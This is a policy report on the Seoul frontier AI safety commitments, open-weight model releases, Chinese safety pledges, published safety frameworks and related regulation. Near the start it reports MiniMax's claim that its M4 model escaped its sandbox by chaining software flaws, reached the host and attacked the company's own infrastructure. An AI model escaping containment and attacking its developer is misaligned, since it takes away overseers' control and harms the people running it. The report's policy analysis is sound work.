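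MiniMax had not published the weights of its latest flagship, M4, as of 4 December 2026, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026). It had launched the 2.74-trillion-parameter model the day before through its API and subscription services. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* reported that the company planned to publish the weights, and Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reported that it hoped to do so within a few weeks, after internal and third-party safety reviews. In February, MiniMax had released the much smaller M2.5 under the MIT licence, as The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"* reported.

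MiniMax says that during development its M4 model broke several modern cryptographic schemes that had no published attacks, and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. By combining several such flaws, the model escaped its sandbox (an isolated testing environment), gained access to the host computer and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company therefore weakened some of M4's cyber skills before offering it to the public. It will reserve a separate Cyber edition for security researchers at institutions it has vetted.

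If MiniMax publishes the weights, much will depend on whether users can restore those skills with further training. MiniMax could have outside reviewers try this before release. It also admits that M4 lags well behind the best models outside China, so it could argue that M4 is not frontier AI, regardless of how much damage it can do.

Mistral and MiniMax both offered access through their own servers before publishing weights. This gives a company time, 23 days in Mistral's case, to watch how people misuse a model while it can still close accounts or withdraw the model. The pledge does not require such an interval. The interval's value depends on whether the company would cancel the release if it found something bad, and cancelling is more embarrassing after a public promise to release the weights by a fixed date.

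### Amazon goes the other way

Until December 2026, Amazon was among the companies that published no comparable model. Its main Nova models were closed, and in July it began winding most of them down to focus on a single flagship from a new research group, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. That group released Ergo with open weights on 1 December. Ergo seems to be that flagship, so Amazon is now probably publishing its strongest model, though it could keep a later, stronger one closed.

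Amazon gave commercial reasons for publishing Ergo's weights. Peter DeSantis, who leads its work on general AI, said that customers wanted control over the models they use and worried about relying on the few companies, most of them Chinese, that supply strong open models. According to ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, he listed their concerns as continuity of supply, security and new regulations. Amazon also rents out computers on which customers can run Ergo, so it can earn money from a model it gives away.

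Meta and Amazon signed the commitments on the same day in 2024, when Meta published the weights of its best models and Amazon did not. By December 2026, roughly the reverse was true. The text of the commitments had not changed, and both companies explained their shifts largely by citing customers and competitors.

### Why open and closed developers both signed

Companies that sold access to closed models had the least to change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, and OpenAI described the pledge when it signed as a step towards wider use of practices like its own. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, called the pledge in many ways the culmination of years of work on global norms. Presumably these companies also liked the idea of competitors accepting duties they had already taken on, although none of them said so.

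Open-weight developers could sign because the text left them free to keep publishing weights. Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute endorsed secure AI and open release in the same sentence. Peng Zhang, Zhipu AI's head, wrote of a responsibility to develop "robust safety measures" and did not mention weights. Signing alongside Google and OpenAI probably also brought both organisations recognition as serious developers, which is useful to a young company seeking customers abroad. This is also an inference, though Aaraj did say she was delighted to join "the other global AI players".

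Smaller business suppliers seem to have had more ordinary concerns. Aidan Gomez of Cohere welcomed the growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and urged companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems. Most of these are not the severe risks the pledge was written for. IBM's privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, stressed effective regulation and corporate accountability. Large customers such as banks tend to ask their suppliers about such things, and a government-backed promise gives suppliers a convenient answer.

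The reasons four more companies joined in February 2025 are harder to explain, because the UK government recorded only that it had added more organisations to the list. NVIDIA sells the chips on which most AI models run, so it gains when more people run models of their own. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reported in December 2026 that NVIDIA was preparing another family of open-weight models. The pledge allowed such releases, so NVIDIA had little reason to fear it. MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined just before the Paris summit, may have wanted the same international standing as Zhipu AI.

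Of the nine signatories that publish the weights of their strongest or near-strongest models, or have promised to, five (Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute) still had no published safety framework in METR's December 2025 list.

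## Which capable open-weight developers never signed?

In late November 2026, most of the strongest downloadable models came from companies that had never signed the Seoul commitments. The scores below, dated 22 November, come from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. They combine nine evaluations of subjects including software engineering, office work, physics and general knowledge. The comparison includes one model per developer.

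| Model | Developer | Home country | Score | Signed at Seoul or later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 | No |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 35 | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | China | 32 | Yes |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 | No |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 | No |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI (Ant Group) | China | 30 | No |
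| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | France | 26 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 20 | No |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | 18 | No |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | United States | 18 | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | United States | 14 | Yes |

Six of the seven highest-scoring models come from developers that did not sign, and the other comes from Zhipu AI, which did. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads by eleven points, more than the gap between second and eighth place.

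The table understates Alibaba's capability because the Qwen model in it has only 27 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses a different scale, the Progress Index. On 20 November, it listed two larger Qwen models at 320 and 318, compared with 323 for GLM-5.3 and 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. StepFun, another Chinese non-signatory, scored 318 with Step 5 Preview, the same as M3.1-Flash, an open model from the signatory MiniMax.

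The small Qwen model scored two points more than Beam 1.0, which has over eighteen times as many parameters, and it can run on one powerful computer. Someone who wants to misuse a model in private may find this one more practical than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose 2.8 trillion parameters need a server full of specialised chips.

The order changes quickly. At the end of April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Moonshot AI and Xiaomi shared first place among open-weight developers, just ahead of DeepSeek. In September, SiliconANGLE reported scores of 46.3 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, while VentureBeat reported 39 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis has since changed the evaluations in its index, and GLM-5.3 scores 32 on the new version, so the September and November scores aren't comparable. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also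 went from just ahead of GLM-5.3 to just behind it, which suggests that a difference of a point or two means little. Even so, a non-signatory held or shared first place on all three dates.

Amazon, a signatory, released Ergo after the November rankings. Two days later, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on the Progress Index with 337, while Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. He also found that a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier. The tests that Amazon published with Ergo gave similar results. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 per cent of the software tasks in DeepSWE, more than Ergo or either of the leading closed models, and 35.7 per cent of the scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench Science, compared with Ergo's 21.3 per cent. Ergo did better on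 Amazon's private software tasks, solving 65.4 per cent to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 58.6, and Amazon also ranked it first among open-weight models on another software test, FrontierSWE v2.

Moonshot AI did not sign the Seoul commitments. A signatory can argue that a model well behind the leaders isn't frontier AI and so isn't covered. If Moonshot had signed, it would have more trouble making that argument about its best model than any other open-weight developer would.

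### The companies outside the pledge

Of the Chinese non-signatories, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Ant Group are large companies that earn most of their money from shopping, games, phones or payments and can afford to give models away. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun are start-ups that specialise in AI. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot AI and in the signatories Zhipu AI and MiniMax, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

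Several non-signatories are based outside China. Thinking Machines and Reflection are American. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in 2025, came fifth in the November table, above every American signatory in it. The Institute of Foundation Models belongs to the Abu Dhabi university that built K2 Think with G42. G42 had signed the commitments, but the university had not.

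Other non-Chinese developers released open models in early 2026 that did not reach the top of the rankings. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Arcee AI, and two smaller models from Sarvam, an Indian company.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so other companies can run the model and charge for access. Artificial Analysis lists well over a dozen that do, including the American firm Databricks. Customers in the United States can therefore use the model without dealing with Moonshot, a Chinese company that never signed the commitments.

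### Why they are absent

Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul pledge approached Chinese companies before the summit because they saw that it would be much less useful without them. He concludes that the companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. But he doesn't name the companies or describe their answers, so it is unclear from his account whether DeepSeek or Alibaba, for example, was invited and declined.

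Some developers are probably missing from the signatories because they were obscure at the time. In January 2025 Singer described DeepSeek as previously little known, so an official drawing up a list in spring 2024 might well have left it out. Thinking Machines did not exist yet. Raschka, who follows new models closely, had not noticed Arcee AI until it released Trinity Large in January 2026.

Alibaba and Tencent, however, were already among the best-known technology companies in China. Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company that signed in May 2024, ranked third among China's suppliers of language models to businesses, so at least two larger suppliers had not signed. Six months after the summit, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, called Tencent's Hunyuan possibly the best open-weight model in the world. DeepSeek became internationally famous in January 2025 with its R1 model, and on 28 January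 Singer suggested that more Chinese companies should sign at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined ten days later, but DeepSeek didn't.

The Chinese government may have influenced some companies' decisions not to sign, though the evidence is indirect. It did not join the ministers' statement at Seoul, but three Chinese companies have joined the pledge, so the government evidently did not prevent this. It could have privately discouraged the largest companies, or they could have decided against signing on their own, because a company the size of Alibaba has more to lose than a start-up from appearing to follow a foreign government. Both explanations are guesses, and no public statement by the companies supports them.

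Singer observes that Chinese officials often launch a domestic version of an international project before they join or endorse the original, because an idea gains legitimacy at home if they can trace it to Chinese roots. For instance, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The domestic safety pledge that appeared seven months after Seoul fits this pattern. The pattern also suggests that more Chinese companies would then join the international pledge, but only two have.

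The summit's format may also have mattered. Two US allies announced the pledge at a time when Washington and Beijing had agreed on little about advanced AI, and a Chinese company might have found it awkward to sign. It was still possible for one to do so, as Zhipu AI did.

The simplest explanation for why developers that became prominent after February 2025 never signed may be that the pledge had stopped growing. As of June 2026, the British list had no new names. Officials may have stopped recruiting, companies may have lost interest, or both.

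The burden of the pledge is a weaker explanation for not signing. Meta and Mistral AI signed without giving up open release, and several signatories never published the framework they had promised, apparently without penalty. A company that disliked the commitments could therefore have signed and done very little. Some non-signatories may have been unwilling to make a promise they didn't intend to keep, but it's at least as likely that they saw nothing to gain from signing.

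### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed their own pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the ministry's guidance, led the effort.

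Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek signed a separate safety pledge, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Singer counts sixteen of its seventeen signatories as new to this kind of promise, which leaves Zhipu AI as the only company that had signed both pledges at the time. The overlap may have grown when MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul pledge two months later. Alibaba and DeepSeek have still not signed the Seoul pledge, but they did make safety promises in the other one.

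The official backing gives the Chinese pledge a kind of force that the Seoul pledge lacks. Companies in China have closer ties to the state than Western ones do, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier work has tended to foreshadow regulation. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups made recommendations and drafted a joint pledge on self-discipline, which became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that broke the current Chinese pledge could therefore annoy a ministry with power over its business, while the British government has no such power over Alibaba.

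Still, China's pledges on catastrophic risk had not become law by June 2026, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* appeared at a conference. The paper recommends that regulators require tests for such risks and oblige leading developers to maintain safety frameworks. Existing rules require providers of public-facing generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But the assessment mostly covers content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and matters such as discrimination and reliability. It was not designed to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

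### How the two texts compare

Singer believes that the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese one because their wording is similar and in places identical. The table compares the main promises, using the Chinese text as described or translated in Singer's *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* and Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025).

| Subject | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 |
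|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Testing before release | Assess risks before deployment | Assess safety before making models and services public |
| Testing at other times | Before and during training, as appropriate | Throughout the model's life, including red-teaming and alignment checks |
| Response to danger | Mitigate it, and don't develop or deploy the model if no measure is enough | Fix vulnerabilities and other risks in good time |
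| Open release | No mention; companies protect unreleased weights | Adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
| Data and infrastructure | Less comprehensive | More comprehensive security requirements |
| Information for outsiders | Publish a safety framework, and share more with trusted parties | Be open with governments and the public about risks and limitations |

The most important difference between the Seoul pledge and the Chinese text is in what happens when a model proves too dangerous. Singer considers red lines, and the steps a company takes when a model reaches one, the core of the Seoul pledge, and says the Chinese text differs on them.

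The Chinese signatories promised to define risk baselines and to manage risk throughout development and deployment, and Pistillo treats this pledge as a similar initiative. But a baseline only measures risk unless the company also commits to act when a model crosses it. A promise to fix problems in good time comes closer to such a commitment, although a company that couldn't fix a problem might still release the model.

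Singer suggests an economic reason for the milder wording. In his interpretation, the Chinese government wants AI to speed up growth, and it was trying to reassure an industry that still remembered the crackdown on technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Red lines might have looked like a return to heavy regulation. A simpler explanation may be that seventeen companies agreed on what all of them could accept.

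The Chinese testing pledge suits open weights better than the Seoul one. The Chinese companies promised to assess safety before models "are made public", which plainly covers posting weights for download, whereas a Seoul signatory could argue, if weakly, that publishing weights is not deployment. The Chinese pledge, as translated, also isn't limited to models that match the best in the world. If it applies to every model, a developer can't escape it by staying a few months behind the leaders, though Singer describes both pledges as focusing on frontier models.

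Alignment checks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, are a useful addition. The promise to keep testing after release is too, though an open-weight developer can't withdraw a model once it is released.

Unlike the Seoul signatories, the Chinese signatories also mentioned open source directly. Singer connects this to the strength of Chinese companies in open models, where DeepSeek and others were already competing well abroad. The subject was too important to their business to leave out. But each company decides for itself what safety measures are "appropriate", and DeepSeek's release rules date from December 2026, two years after it signed.

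Suppose one of the seventeen companies wants to publish a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks but becomes a capable hacking tool once someone retrains it. The company has promised to test the model first and take appropriate measures. It could train the model to refuse more firmly, add a warning to the licence, publish the weights and reasonably claim to have kept its promise. A Seoul signatory would at least need to argue that the risk stayed below its threshold or that the pledge didn't apply.

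Each company defines its own limits under both the Chinese text and the Seoul commitments, but the Seoul signatories also promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, which gave outsiders something to check.

### What has happened since

The Chinese companies updated their pledge in July 2025 at a session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association. Five companies that had not signed in December 2024 joined the new version. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, it includes a promise to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. The paper describes this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The change brings the Chinese text somewhat closer to the concerns behind the Seoul pledge, but the promise to prevent abuse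 is still general and doesn't state a level of risk at which a company would hold a model back.

The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a more demanding set of guidelines for Chinese companies, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its "yellow lines" give early warning and call for stronger protection, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk in areas such as cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control over an AI system. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. The framework is much closer to what the Seoul signatories promised than the Chinese companies' pledge is, but its publishers offered it as an example for developers to adopt, and its publication did not commit any company to follow it.

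DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including their ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. It did not publish those evaluations, so outsiders can't tell what the tests found or whether the results affected a release. This is especially unfortunate for an open-weight developer, because its users might want to know what a model can do once they remove its safeguards.

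CAICT, the think tank that announced the pledge, has tested some of the signatories' models. In a November 2025 report, it evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to write complete attack code. A company would need to answer a similar question before publishing the weights of a strong coding model. But CAICT was studying the models' security, not checking whether each company had kept its promises.

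## Which signatories published the safety framework they promised?

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR counted six that had published none. It listed IBM and Samsung Electronics separately because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on users' own devices. The six without a framework included Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, whose open-weight models were the strongest from any signatory in the November 2026 rankings. Neither had published a framework by June 2026.

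### From the first policy to the Paris deadline

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before Seoul, so they could keep the new promise mostly by updating them. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to November 2026, five of them from that year.

The other thirteen original signatories had almost nine months to publish a framework. Meta published its framework only days before the Paris summit. An early version of METR's list, apparently from February or March 2025, includes eleven published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen companies, although xAI still called its document a draft. The eleventh came from Magic, one of the four late signatories. NVIDIA, another of the four, was not on that list, but by the end of March METR counted twelve frameworks. The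 total was still twelve in December, so the companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks did not publish one that year.

METR records only whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, assessed whether the original sixteen signatories had done everything they promised. On 19 February 2025 it reported that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, although Meta and xAI had published documents. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but they show how much a count of published documents leaves out.

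In the version of its safety framework published around the time of the Paris summit, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopted similar ones. The Seoul commitments contain no such exception. Google was open about the pressure it faces from competitors, but readers couldn't tell from the framework whether Google would hold back a dangerous model if a rival had already released one.

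### Mistral AI and Zhipu AI since December 2025

The other four companies that METR listed as not having published a framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. The evidence on them ends in December 2025, and any of them could have published one since.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, records that Mistral and Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad) both signed at Seoul and that neither had published a framework. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and grades leading developers twice a year. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Mistral came last, with 0.33 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Zhipu came fifth with 0.88, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

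Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index was designed for closed models and penalised open-weight ones, according to La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. It argued that companies that download its models decide how to calibrate and deploy them, and can build the safety controls that their situation requires. It also said that it complied with the EU's AI Act.

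This argument has some merit where a grade depends on monitoring users, which an open-weight developer can't do, but it does not explain the missing framework. Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA all published both weights and frameworks, and a developer that gives customers control of a model still has to decide whether it is safe to release. Three Chinese companies that publish weights also placed above Mistral in the same ranking. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had chosen not to answer its questionnaire.

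Mistral does some of the work that a framework would describe. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reported that governments and corporate customers tested Mistral Large 4 before its weights came out, and that Mistral used what it learned to improve the released version. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete.

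Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell which test result would have stopped Mistral from releasing Large 4. Mistral said that the model solved 93 per cent of the exercises in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, while leading closed models scored close to zero because they refused parts of the tasks. The company presented this as good news for defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, but the figure could also worry someone who expects attackers to download the model. A framework would have required Mistral to decide how much hacking skill was too much before it saw the score. Pierre Stock of Mistral acknowledged that once the model was out it was "impossible to contain access".

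Zhipu cooperated more with the institute and answered the survey. The index describes it as more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some procedures for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from its internal use of models. But its rating largely reflected the rules that all Chinese developers face. The reviewers thought Zhipu relied too much on government guidance. One comment called this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

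Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No other head of a company in the index had signed. The ban would go much further than anything in the Seoul text, but Zhang's company had still not published the limits it had promised to set for itself.

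### Are open-weight developers worse at keeping the promise?

Five of the six companies without a framework, all but Inflection AI, have published the weights of a general-purpose model. This is weak evidence that open-weight developers neglect the promise, because fifteen of the twenty signatories had published weights of some kind by the end of 2025. Six signatories picked at random would include four or five open-weight developers on average.

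Comparing compliance across groups is a better test. The table uses METR's December 2025 list and counts IBM and Samsung as not having published. The second row covers companies whose best model was open at the time, or close to it, which includes Meta but not yet Amazon.

| Group | Published a framework | Among all other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Had published the weights of any general-purpose model | 9 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
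| Published the weights of their best model | 4 of 9 | 8 of 11 |
| Based in the United States | 9 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 |
| Signed the White House commitments in 2023 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Sixty per cent of the companies that had released some model weights published a safety framework, the same share as among those that had released none. Companies that released the weights of their best model published one less often, and only Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere and G42 in that group did so.

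Accounting for the companies' home countries removes most of the gap between open-weight developers and the other signatories. Outside the United States, two of the six companies whose best model was open had published a framework, as had one of the three others, a third of each group. Among American companies, two of the three whose best model was open had published one, compared with seven of the eight others. The American groups are so small that one more framework, from IBM, whose best model was open, would have given the open-weight developers the higher rate there.

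Location matters more, although it is hard to say why. American signatories may have faced closer attention from journalists, employees and legislators, and most had already made similar promises to their own government. No Chinese signatory had published a framework, perhaps because they preferred to deal with domestic regulators, who had not asked for one. But home country doesn't fully explain who published. Mistral, which is French, had not, and neither had the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, although G42, also based there, had.

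Company size explains less about who published. Magic is a small start-up and published a framework, while IBM and Samsung are among the largest companies on the list. Mistral is unlikely to be held back by a lack of money. News.at reported that Mistral raised three billion euros in September 2026 at a valuation of more than 21 billion, in a round led by Samsung, another signatory. Zhipu was worth seven billion dollars when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.

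Membership of the Frontier Model Forum best matches the record of which companies published a framework, since all six members in the table (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had done so. The forum writes guidance on safety frameworks, which probably helped. However, three of the six had frameworks before Seoul, and companies that already take safety seriously are more likely to join such a body.

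Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found a similar pattern in companies' responses to eight earlier commitments. They turned the commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had its models tested by outsiders, and answered them for sixteen companies using what each had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The six forum members had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, and companies that signed in the first round in July 2023 tended to score higher than those that signed later.

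Apple joined only in July 2024, so it had less time to act. The researchers could see only what companies disclosed, and a company with a large policy staff usually discloses more. The researchers' scores, like METR's count, are therefore a better guide to openness than to conduct.

Companies did worst on the security of unreleased weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI and NVIDIA. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Wang and colleagues also thought the promise was a poor fit for some signatories because they largely did not develop models, and recommended tailoring commitments to particular kinds of company.

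An open-weight developer needs to protect a model from theft until its release as much as any other developer does, because a stolen model reaches attackers before anyone has finished testing it. Meta now keeps its strongest models closed, so it has even more reason to explain how it protects them.

The comparisons give little support to the idea that publishing weights makes a company break its promise, but they can't rule out a weaker effect. A company whose main product is a downloadable model has more to lose from writing down a threshold, since it might later have to withhold a release its customers are waiting for. Mistral and Zhipu are in that position, but so was Meta when it published its framework in February 2025.

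### What the published frameworks are worth

A company can technically keep the promise by publishing a very thin document. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined all twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI developers manage risk. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for every score.

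Of the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Cohere is an open-weight developer, but one case is weak evidence about other open-weight developers. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the paper concluded that companies could improve a good deal without inventing anything new.

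The researchers gave each company a separate score for how clearly it defined the amount of risk it would accept, and none reached 25 per cent. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This is a serious weakness because the documents are supposed to let others judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Responsibility within the companies was often just as unclear. Only Anthropic described in any detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Companies often said that they "may consider" steps as important as pausing development. Several also measured risk against what competitors had done. If all of them did so, each could lower its standards a little because another had, without breaking its own rules.

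The low scores need some care, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also noted that a company's practice might be better or worse than its documents. Their criteria came from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and the researchers accepted that a young industry would score poorly. Even so, the results make Cohere, which METR counts as having published a framework, look less different from Mistral, which METR does not. Cohere's customers can read its framework, but judging by these scores, they would learn little from it about when the company would refuse to release a model.

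Published frameworks can also become weaker, which a count of them would not show. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments less specific without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had promised to give reasons for changes. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. These four companies have some of the best records on publication.

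### How far the law has replaced the promise

Since 2025, some of what the companies promised at Seoul has become a legal duty under the EU's AI Act, which places obligations on developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission completed a code of practice that companies can sign to show they are meeting those obligations. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by some other means that it complies.

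The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* addresses many of the same topics as the Seoul commitments. Under it, developers adopt a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they must define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might exceed the highest tier. The Seoul commitments allow much vaguer thresholds.

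The table shows how the seven Seoul signatories in the 2026 index had responded by June of that year. The grades cover only their safety frameworks.

| Company | Published a framework? | EU code of practice | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Yes | Declined | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Signed the safety and security chapter only | D |
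| Zhipu AI | No | No public stance | D- |
| Mistral AI | No | Signed | F |

Meta published its safety framework but refused to sign the European code, while Mistral signed the code but published no framework, so whether a company signs one voluntary text seems a poor guide to how it will treat another.

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most powerful ones, which helps explain Mistral's position. On its legal pages, Mistral classifies Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, only as a "General Purpose AI Model". If Mistral considers that the model carries no systemic risk, it can sign the code and comply with the AI Act without having to write a framework. A company can similarly decide that its models fall outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI, and no regulator can challenge that decision.

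Mistral Large 4, the company's largest model, is a harder case. Officials presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used a very large amount of computing power, and the Act's exemptions for freely licensed models don't apply to models with systemic risk. Mistral did not state in its documents how it classified Large 4 when it published the weights, according to news.at. If the model does pose systemic risk under the Act, Mistral needs a framework regardless of the Seoul pledge.

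However, the public might never see the full document. Stelling and colleagues say the code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models. A company can therefore meet the European requirement without publishing everything it promised to publish at Seoul. Mistral may even have given officials a framework that METR and the Future of Life Institute cannot count. A regulator with access to confidential details may scrutinise a company better than the public can, but researchers and competitors can't compare frameworks they haven't seen.

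California goes further on publication. Its law SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and a vaguely written framework is harder to violate. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar publication requirement.

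So far the laws seem to have had the most effect on companies that already had a framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions of theirs as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. Mistral and Zhipu had done nothing comparable by June 2026, but the European Commission had not yet gained its enforcement powers.

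The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. From that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so European officials would need to ask for the framework before the developer published the weights.

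## How do the signatories' frameworks treat a weight release?

Meta and OpenAI both say that before publishing a model's weights, they try to find out what the model could do after a skilled attacker had retrained it. Each names a level of risk at which it would not publish without further protection. NVIDIA and Cohere, which also published the weights of their best models in 2025, promised much less. When METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, it found that neither company's framework set conditions for halting a deployment.

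Vague wording does more harm in a framework that covers weight releases than in one that covers only hosted models. When a company runs a model itself, a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" can mean adding filters and watching for abusive customers, but the company can do neither once the weights are public. A useful framework would show whether it covers open weights, whether a weight release faces a stricter test than access through a service, whether the company tests the model with the kinds of changes an outsider could make, and which test results would stop the release.

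### Meta's first framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. In the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), it tied the framework to its Seoul commitment and argued that open source gives people free access to powerful and often expensive technology.

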